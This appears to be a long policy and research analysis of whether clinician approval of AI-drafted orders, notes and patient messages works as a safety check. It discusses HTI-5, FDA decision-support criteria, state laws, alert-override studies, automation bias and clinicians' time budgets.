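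Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required certified software to offer users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the developer supplies, including who funded its development, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The rule also required developers to manage the risks of these tools. In December 2025, the federal office proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop both requirements.

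ASTP/ONC argued in the proposal that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one, but hospitals have little reason to publish usage figures, so the lack of them is weak evidence that the attributes went unused. The proposal kept the feedback requirement and changed only its number.

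The audit log requirements were at greater risk. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists 34 certification criteria for removal, including all those on privacy and security, three of which concern audit logs. ASTP/ONC said that hospitals sometimes wanted a separate product to log activity across all their systems, but certification had pushed vendors to build logging into the EHR. It also offered an alternative that would keep the three audit criteria.

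The final version, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, is much narrower. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removes 14 of the 60 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It drops the source attributes and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools. Pennic reports that the programme's basic privacy and security requirements remain, which suggests that certified software will still have to keep an audit log. In any case, the separate federal security rule for health data requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient information.

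As of early December 2026, the rule is final but not yet in force. Most of it takes effect on 28 December and a few parts on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, accepts that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside. But it argues, as did some commenters on the proposal, that the real readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor these tools. A committee could use the attributes to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did. Now it will have them only if the hospital's contract requires it. This matters to auditors because an error rate of 2% is hard to judge without knowing whether the vendor's own tests found 2% or 0.2%.

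### What a useful audit would do

Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record the alerts their staff override, the AI outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. Its example comes from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. People outside the programme can work out that reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved only because both decisions were recorded.

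Those figures contain a good deal of information about the AI's refusals but none about whether the 62% it approved were sound. Audits of clinical recommendations can easily fail to check whether accepted recommendations were sound, because these look like successes and the rejected ones attract attention.

A made-up month shows how much this can hide. Suppose clinicians at one hospital receive 10,000 AI-drafted orders. They sign 9,400 unchanged, edit 400 and reject 200. If 2% of the unchanged orders contain a meaningful error, 188 wrong orders have gone through, and a review of the rejected pile would find none of them. A random sample of 300 unchanged orders should turn up about six. If the reviewers find no errors in 300, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the size of the sample.)

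A rate below 1% would still allow up to 94 wrong orders a month. That isn't reassuring enough for dangerous drugs, so the hospital should sample more of the orders for these drugs and for patients such as those with poor kidney function.

The AI's recommendation can also influence reviewers. A pharmacist who sees the signed order first may find it reasonable for the same reasons the doctor did. It is better to give her the chart without the order, ask what she would prescribe, and compare her answer with the order. This is slow, which is another reason to review only a sample of orders.

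Some errors become visible only later, when the patient gets worse or someone stops the drug. Samal and colleagues looked at orders that doctors had signed from the alert and then discontinued within about a year. In eight cases the doctor had given "error" as the reason, and the researchers read those charts. In four, the patient had told the doctor about the mistake. One patient had noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and removed it.

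The feedback record would have counted those four orders as successes for the alert. The search found them only because a patient spoke up and a doctor then chose "error" from a menu, so it would have missed any mistake that nobody noticed.

Comparing outcomes is harder than finding errors because patients whose doctors override a warning may be sicker than those whose doctors accept it, and may do worse regardless of the advice. The trial handled this well by logging when the alert would have appeared for doctors in the comparison group, without showing it to them. The researchers could then compare similar patients with and without the advice, which produced the figures of 49.9% and 34.6%. A hospital could do the same when it introduces an AI tool, by switching it on in some clinics first and logging its output in the others without displaying it.

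This research project covered one alert, and most of its results appeared years after the alert had run. A standing audit would have to be quicker and cheaper, and would probably be cruder. But the study shows that an ordinary commercial EHR can already hold most of the necessary data: what the alert proposed, what the doctor clicked and signed, and when she stopped the drug.

Reading time is also useful if the EHR logs both when a draft appears on the screen and when the clinician signs it. It is most informative in extreme cases, such as when a doctor signs 200 words of drafted discharge instructions four seconds after they appear and so can't have read them all. But two seconds may be enough for a repeat prescription that the doctor has just discussed with the patient, and a draft may stay open for five minutes only because a phone call interrupted the doctor.

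Differences in acceptance rates between clinicians also need careful interpretation. If one doctor signs 99% of drafts unchanged and a colleague signs 85%, the first may be inattentive, have simpler patients, or get better drafts by dictating more clearly. The hospital should compare them on the same type of order and over enough cases. With 50 drafts each, a gap between 96% and 88% is four drafts and could easily be chance. If a gap persists, the sampled orders should show whether the doctor who accepts more also lets more errors through.

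How the hospital uses the results will affect the data it gets later. If it ranks doctors by acceptance rate or reading time, some will learn to change a word in each draft or wait a few seconds before clicking. The sampled error rate is harder to game, because the only reliable way to improve it is to sign fewer wrong orders.

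## The case for clinician approval as the main safeguard

The doctor in the gabapentin case cut the dose because she remembered a kidney result, but software could have caught the problem too, since the result was in the chart. A stronger reason to make clinician approval the main safeguard is that clinicians can know things the chart leaves out.

The clinician may know that the patient lives alone, fell twice last winter without reporting it, or has already tried a sister's tablets. If something doesn't fit, the clinician can examine the patient's feet or ask another question before signing. A second program checking the draft against the record would have none of this information, and it would repeat any mistake in the record. AMIA's *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI*, a page for a policy forum, calls "contextual judgment under uncertainty" health care's "primary safety mechanism".

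Approval also comes early enough to prevent harm. A monitoring team may find a bad prescription only after the patient has taken the tablets. And the doctor judges each order for the patient who will receive it, whereas testing before launch covers only a sample of what a language model might write.

A faulty model update can show the same error to every doctor in a hospital at once. Hundreds of doctors then have a chance to notice it, and only a few need to report it for the hospital to switch the tool off. Clinician approval also needs no new institution, because doctors are already trained and licensed, and pharmacists and nurses already act on a doctor's signature.

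A made-up example shows how much approval might reduce errors. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 orders and 200 are wrong. If doctors correct 70% of the wrong ones, 60 remain. Doctors will also wrongly change some correct drafts. If they do this to one in every 500 correct drafts, they add about 20 errors, which leaves about 80 wrong orders instead of 200.

Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that doctors correct, and *w* the share of right drafts that doctors make wrong. The error rate after approval is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Approval lowers the error rate when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. If the AI improved until only 20 of the 10,000 drafts were wrong, and the doctors behaved as before, they would correct 14 errors and add about 20. So the case for approval is strongest while the AI makes a fair number of mistakes and doctors are good at spotting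 them.

### How US device law relies on the clinician

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for developers:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
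2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

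Software has to meet all four criteria, the first two of which concern the data it uses. A single potassium result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device.

The other two depend on the clinician. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if exempt software could give a doctor the same advice. Exempt software can reach hospitals without FDA first checking its safety and effectiveness, so the clinician's judgment replaces part of the review that FDA does for devices.

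For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which patient data it needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. FDA also recommends that the output show the facts that matter for the particular patient, including any missing data. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

In one FDA example, a program that qualifies for the exemption lists treatment options for kidney failure, the guidelines behind them and what was missing from the record, and shows how the patient matches each option. In another, FDA treats a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but doesn't tell the doctor which facts from the record it uses or which of them influenced the result.

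The criterion concerns what the software enables a professional to do. FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their design works, but the exemption doesn't depend on evidence that doctors in ordinary practice read the explanation.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 version had interpreted the third criterion as requiring a list of options. Under that reading, a developer whose software found only one suitable drug apparently had to list others as well or accept regulation.

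FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends one antibiotic and software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. For several examples, FDA adds that the output should be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional. This enforcement policy therefore depends heavily on a professional approving the output.

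*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, describes such software as exempt. Covington's account is more precise. FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute but chosen not to enforce it in these cases, and it could reverse that choice without any change in the law.

FDA also doesn't explain how to decide that only one option is appropriate. The US label for gabapentin allows a range of daily doses at the kidney function in the example. Software that drafts only "300 mg once a day" gives one of several acceptable doses, and it is unclear whether the tolerance covers it.

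FDA used to count urgency against software under the third criterion. It now does so mainly under the fourth, because a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can benefit from the tolerance, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is a device, as is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

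FDA's reason is automation bias, which it says can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. FDA considers the bias worse when there is little time. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. His criticism of the citation is fair, but researchers have since found the same tendency in clinicians.

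The rule on urgency leaves a large gap because FDA considers how quickly a decision has to be made but does not limit how many decisions a clinician may face. A doctor with forty drafts to sign at the end of a clinic may also have too little time to review each one, even though none is urgent.

The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one method a developer might describe. Covington points out that the guidance leaves open how FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals. In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on these devices over the coming year.

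### A drafting tool under the four criteria

Ochsner Health was an early user of AI-drafted replies to patients. *Never terse, always on* (Lubell, 2024) describes Ochsner's pilot of GPT-4 inside Epic's software at about 30 clinics. The model read a patient's message and chart, highlighted worrying symptoms and drafted an answer. If a patient complained of nausea, for example, it could look for a medicine that might be the cause.

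The 2026 criteria give a mixed result for a tool like this:

| Criterion | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | The tool works on text. Interpreting a photograph of a rash would change the answer. |
| Medical information | Met | It uses the patient's message, diagnoses and medicines. |
| Recommendations to a professional | Probably met | A member of the care team sees the draft before the patient does. |
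| Independent review | Uncertain | The reviewer can open the chart, but may not be able to see why the model chose its answer. A message about chest pain would also be urgent. |

Some drafts might not need the exemption. Ochsner instructed the model not to recommend medical changes, such as a different drug, and FDA has previously treated some help with documentation as administrative support. A draft that confirms an appointment contains no clinical recommendation, but one that attributes nausea to a particular drug comes much closer to a diagnosis.

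Who does the reviewing also matters. FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or another authority. At Ochsner, the reviewer could be a physician or another member of the care team. A registered nurse would meet FDA's definition, but an assistant without any such credential would not.

Ochsner's safeguards were mostly meant to get staff to read the drafts. It required them to review each draft, trained them on the model's errors and measured the time between opening a message and sending the reply. FDA's fourth criterion is about giving reviewers enough information. A hospital needs both, because reviewers can check a draft only if they read it and can see what it is based on.

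### What AMIA proposes and what vendors say

AMIA supports human oversight but doesn't think the clinician can provide it alone. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes "human-in-the-loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and suggests four loops in which people should have a role.

In the design loop, clinicians and patients help create and refine the tool. For the gabapentin order, they might ask the developer to show the latest kidney result beside the dose. The clinical loop, which contains the approval step, is the use of the tool during care, including who interprets its output and whether they accept, modify or override it.

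The governance loop covers which tools a hospital deploys, who approves them and on what evidence. A committee might let the scribe draft drug names but require the doctor to enter the frequency. In the learning loop, people monitor the tool after launch, check its accuracy and fairness, and take responsibility for updates. If doctors keep correcting the same drug, someone in this loop should find out why.

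AMIA wants oversight to increase with the risk of harm. Systems that act on patient data without a clinician would face the strictest regulation. AMIA says tools that a clinician mediates are generally lower in risk. At a minimum, it asks developers to be open about their training data and to state when a tool should and shouldn't be used, much as a drug label does. It also wants people, not only a second AI, to review a system's explanations and documentation.

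AMIA favours consistent federal rules over a patchwork of state laws. It also proposes a partnership of government agencies, industry, clinicians and patients to test AI, including a Medicare pilot on how people and AI work together.

AMIA is cautious about the human "check" partly because a clinician has limited information during a visit. It adds that doctors train for years in medicine, not computation, yet hospitals expect them to know when to override an algorithm. The case for clinician approval is more defensible when the clinician remains the last check before harm and other people make sure she can do the job than when it relies on her signature alone.

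The American Medical Association takes a similar position. At its June 2026 meeting, its delegates adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. The association will also work on standards for showing the evidence behind a recommendation, so that physicians can evaluate it.

Vendors largely agree in public. At Epic's August 2026 meeting, TechTarget reported, Judy Faulkner told customers that people bring judgment, common sense, empathy and intuition, while AI brings pattern recognition across huge data sets and "never gets tired". Epic also says that clinicians must review suggested orders, and Microsoft calls its suggestions memory aids.

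These statements are weak evidence that review works, because a vendor has commercial reasons to keep a clinician in the process even if she rarely changes a draft. Her independent review can help keep the software outside device regulation, and her signature makes her responsible for the order.

### Laws that require or reward review

American states are writing many of the rules on AI in health care. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on the subject in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

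California law gives clinics an incentive to have clinicians review AI-written messages. Under a 2024 law (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define those words or specify how to check that the review happened. Ochsner, in Louisiana, told patients about the AI even after a clinician had edited and approved the message, so a hospital can require review and still tell patients about the AI.

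The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record only if they review all records created with AI. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, with a higher limit for misusing patient data for profit.

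A newer California law, AB 1979, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals.

On the day he signed that law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override decision support. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports his objection that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. The commissioner may well be the wrong person to decide them, but the veto weakens the safeguard because a doctor who expects trouble for rejecting the hospital's software has a reason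 to approve its recommendations.

Utah has drafted the most demanding definition of review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a proposal that state officials posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The proposal's definition of "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it, and to have the authority to change or reject it.

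The draft also lists five practices that would not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- looking at an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, and nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- leaving the review to a clinician who has too much to check, or who lacks the time or the facts to judge each output

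The last item addresses the problem of a doctor having forty drafts to sign at the end of a clinic. If Utah adopted it, a signature on each draft would not be enough to prove that the doctor had reviewed it. A regulator would also have to look at the doctor's workload, and someone would have to set a limit on the number of drafts.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

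These duties don't yet apply because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems the Act lists as high-risk because of their use now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those covered by EU product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. AlgeriaTech, reporting on the proposal before its adoption, placed AI in medical devices in the later group. That group would include much of the software that recommends treatment.

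Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve every output. In some cases, a hospital could comply by having trained staff watch the system and stop it when necessary. The article supports human control in general, while the Texas law and the Utah draft are closer to the idea that a clinician should check each result.

### Whether a clinician who can review does review

FDA's exemption and the vendors' assurances both rest on the assumption that a clinician who can review a recommendation will do so. That isn't obviously true. The doctor can open the kidney result, knows what it means and has the authority to change the dose, but she may still sign without looking.

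Defenders of clinician approval argue that hospitals can make it an effective check by giving doctors training, clear displays and enough time. If doctors sign whatever appears, defenders say, the hospital should fix the conditions behind this before it gives up on approval.

Training is the easiest of these to provide. Ochsner required every team using its message tool to complete a module on the model's limitations, including its tendency to invent facts. A doctor can know that a model makes mistakes without knowing which draft contains one, so training can't do much without the other two. The EU once required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff, but now requires them only to support its development, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

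A clear display can draw a doctor's attention to the part of a draft most likely to be wrong. The FDA advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. For the gabapentin order, the screen could show the kidney result and its date beside the dose, and mark "three times a day" as something the doctor never said. She could check both in a few seconds. A page on how the developer trained the model would not help her much, although it could help the committee that chose the tool.

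California's SB 503, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give those committees more information. According to Reed Smith, it requires developers to provide summaries of their training data, how they evaluated the system and how hospitals should monitor it. The law is mainly about bias, but the documents would replace some of the information that federal certification will stop requiring on 28 December 2026.

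Enough time for review is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the software drafts four orders for each. At 30 seconds an order, proper review takes 40 minutes, not counting the time she spends reading notes and messages. She would have spent some of those 40 minutes writing the orders anyway. But if the hospital expects the software to save her an hour and books extra patients into that hour, she has to fit the review around their appointments. A hospital that relies on her approval has to schedule those 40 minutes or reduce the number of drafts.

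## The case that approval cannot carry that weight

Even if a hospital gave a doctor 40 minutes to review AI drafts, it would not know how carefully she would use the time. Critics of clinician approval expect her attention to lapse before she has reviewed them all. Careful checking takes time that the hospital bought the software to save, and people are bad at spotting rare errors in a system that is usually right. The critics accept that a clinician has to sign, but they think clinicians will too often sign after only glancing at the draft.

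In *Clinician in the loop*, a 2026 analysis in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues say the approval model rests on a "fragile assumption" that doctors can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software. They argue that the model shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

### Two decades of drug alerts

For more than twenty years, ordering software has warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors have mostly overridden the warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

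Override rates can't show whether the alerts or the doctors were at fault. Suppose doctors override 90 of every 100 alerts. If only ten alerts matter for the patient and the doctors act on those ten, the doctors are judging correctly and the other 90 alerts waste their time. If 60 matter, the doctors are overriding at least 50 useful alerts. Someone has to read the charts to find out which is happening.

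Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, did this for kidney alerts, the kind that might have stopped the gabapentin order. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. The researchers checked 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 appropriate. Most of those 85 involved patients whose kidney function had dipped briefly or was fluctuating around the drug's threshold.

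Doctors did better with the drug interaction alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), which studied primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The researchers judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate, but they sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts. Some of the other overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous drug reaction.

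Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text beside the order, and doctors didn't have to respond to them.

| Study | Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Kidney alerts, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
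| Slight and colleagues | Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% |
| Park and colleagues | Mostly dose and kidney alerts, emergency department | 92.9% | 95.8% |

The Seoul doctors had the highest override rate and were nearly always right to override, while the doctors who received the outpatient kidney alerts overrode less often and were usually wrong to do so.

Only 28 of the 382 Seoul alerts were relevant to the patient. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 354 times, about as often as the actual doctors, who responded appropriately 353 times, with six other responses that the reviewers couldn't judge. But that doctor would have missed all 28 relevant alerts, while the actual doctors missed 15. The reviewers' independent judgments agreed only modestly. The researchers also chose these alerts because doctors often overrode them, so other alerts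 may well be better.

Missing a relevant alert can be dangerous. In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney alerts, the figures were 30.8 and zero.

Even counting overrides is hard. An earlier study at the Seoul hospital used computer logs and put the override rate at 61.9%. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that many doctors had deleted an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. (The two studies also differed in which alerts they covered and which drug database the software used.)

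Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a newly admitted patient's home medications. The reminder also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the chart, and that clinician could do little except dismiss it.

Alert fatigue may have more than one cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations, that doctors have too much information to process and that they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Reducing the total number of alerts should help if the cause is overload, and repeating the same alert less often should help if it is desensitisation.

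In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who had seen more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with about 70% for everyone else. This fits desensitisation, but some of the 40 may have been specialists who knew the drugs well and had good reasons to disagree.

### Fewer and better alerts

Defenders of clinician approval can answer that this record is mostly evidence against bad alerts, which hospitals can turn off. In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began Clickbusters, a programme in which clinicians and informatics staff reviewed alerts and fixed or removed the poor ones. After two rounds they had reviewed 84 alerts, about a fifth of the rule-based alerts in use, according to Vanderbilt's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022). *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy et al., 2022) reports that weekly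 alerts fell by more than 70,000, or 15.43%.

This was a real improvement, but the same figures imply that roughly 380,000 alerts a week remained. They don't measure whether doctors paid more attention to those alerts or whether patients were safer.

A more drastic redesign may achieve more. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review article, describes an academic medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and rebuilt it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

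Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity. Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for the more dangerous interactions and passive messages for the least serious. They also suggest sending fewer kidney alerts to kidney specialists. Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and hides those alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, found only single-site evidence that this is feasible. If such software had learned from the outpatient kidney alerts, it might have hidden many that the doctors were wrong to ignore.

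Better targeting changes how doctors respond. In a randomised trial of heart-drug alerts, *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, clinicians engaged with 66 of 106 carefully designed alerts and 17 of 59 commercial ones, where "engaged" means only that they didn't dismiss the alert outright. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the carefully designed alerts and none of the commercial ones.

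An even narrower set of alerts warned about common painkillers only when a genetic test showed that the patient would break them down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts (63%), according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. When the patient had taken such a drug before, they accepted 40%.

Doctors respond to computer advice when it is rare and usually relevant. That supports keeping a clinician in the process, but it doesn't solve the problem of errors in drafted orders. An alert points the doctor to a possible mistake, while a wrong dose in a drafted order looks the same as a correct one.

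### Drafts that are usually right

In a 2024 JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter object to relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe. They argue that people are prone to error and that telling them to be watchful does not reliably prevent it. They propose designing AI tools so that clinicians can watch them more effectively, rather than abandoning human oversight.

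Clinicians can fail to catch an AI's errors for several reasons, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality. If the AI rarely errs, they may become less vigilant over time and miss the few errors it makes, an effect known as vigilance decrement. They may also examine a suggestion less closely when it matches what they already suspect. And once they have seen a plausible diagnosis, they may not think of less common ones.

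This makes drafts harder to fix than alerts. Better alerts give a doctor more reason to read each one, because a larger share deserve her attention, but better drafts give her less reason to read them, because fewer need correcting. If 98% of drafted orders are right, a doctor who signs all of them unread will be right 98% of the time. Patients benefit when drafts contain fewer errors, but the doctor's review also catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

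When a doctor ignores an alert, she goes ahead with her own plan. Inattention has the opposite effect when she signs a draft without reading it, because she then goes ahead with the software's plan. The main worry has shifted from doctors rejecting good alerts out of habit to doctors accepting bad advice from language models because it reads well.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians skip checks. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked, on average, 70% of drafts line by line. The true figure could be lower, because people may overstate how carefully they check. Users who trusted the tools more checked less. Nearly two-thirds of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

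In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases with AI. The clinicians tended to scan the output for one detail that confirmed their thinking and then move on. In a simulated inbox study summarized by Epocrates, a medical reference service, participants sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

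*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them critically.

But clinicians don't accept all drafts so readily. In a New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots also used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

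One likely reason is that a message draft is easy to ignore. The drafts in these pilots were usually longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so a doctor who wanted to send two lines could type them faster than she could trim the draft. Signing a drafted order takes one click, which is much faster than starting again. The danger of careless acceptance is therefore probably greatest for orders and notes, where rejecting the draft creates work.

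Review can also work very well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who find a mistake in most notes have good reason to keep looking, but the result doesn't show how well they would do if one note in fifty were wrong.

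### The work of checking

Checking also takes work that hospitals often fail to count. *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, a perspective article in Health Management, Policy and Innovation (Modi, 2026), calls this "verification work", the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI output before acting.

Suppose the software flags a ward patient as high risk. The doctor may already know the patient is getting worse, but she still has to look at the data behind the score, acknowledge the flag and record whether she agrees. She used to make this judgment in her head, but now it requires work on a screen that ordinary measures of productivity usually don't count.

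Some hospitals also track how often clinicians override AI. Modi writes that clinicians in some organisations feel they have to explain more when they reject the AI's advice than when they follow it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues illustrate this pressure with an example from thyroid care. A specialist examines a lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. More time to review the image would help her judge it, but wouldn't remove the pressure to agree with the tool.

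The effects of AI on clinicians' workload are mixed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. In a children's emergency department, clinicians' workload score rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced a sepsis prediction tool. Radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 minutes without it. But ambient scribes reduced workload and burnout in studies that mainly followed volunteers for fairly short periods.

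None of the 21 studies measured the burden of verification with a validated scale. Poor design or unfamiliarity could explain why some tools made work harder, and so could that burden. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a controlled trial, gives some evidence against the burden as an explanation. Doctors who used AI became faster at documentation and made slightly fewer revisions, though the drop in revisions was not clearly larger than in the comparison group. Fewer revisions could mean better drafts or less careful reading.

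Modi thinks hospitals can prevent most of the extra work by removing an existing task before they add an AI tool, making overrides easy, and measuring fatigue alongside accuracy. Drafted messages are an obvious place to start. In New York, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. If it could identify those messages in advance, clinicians would have far fewer drafts to look at.

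### One day's time budget

The 40 minutes in the earlier example covered only orders, but a fuller budget for the same day has to include notes and messages. Suppose a primary care doctor sees 20 patients for 20 minutes each in an eight-hour day, which leaves 80 minutes between visits. The software drafts a note and four orders for each patient, and also drafts replies to 30 messages.

| Drafts | Number | Quick check | Careful check |
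|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 20 | 55 seconds each: 18 minutes | 4.5 minutes each: 90 minutes |
| Orders | 80 | 10 seconds each: 13 minutes | 30 seconds each: 40 minutes |
| Replies to patients | 30 | 36 seconds each: 18 minutes | 60 seconds each: 30 minutes |
| Total | 130 | About 50 minutes | 160 minutes |

Three of the times come from measurements. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small proof-of-concept study, orthopaedic physicians took an average of 55 seconds to edit an AI-drafted note. The 4.5 minutes is the average editing time in simulations cited in *For the record*. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* gives a typical inbox load of 150 messages in an hour and a half, or 36 seconds each. The other times and the numbers of drafts are guesses.

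If 30 of the 150 messages have drafts, the other 120 take 72 minutes at the usual pace. The doctor then has eight minutes left for checks that take at least 50.

The doctor could take even longer if she wrote everything herself. The orthopaedic physicians needed 81 seconds to write a note from scratch. In another study that Gong and colleagues reviewed, documentation time fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes with a scribe, which would save about 18 minutes over 20 visits. So AI can save the doctor time and still not leave enough for careful checking, because her day was already too full. In one time-and-motion study, physicians did another hour or two of record work every evening.

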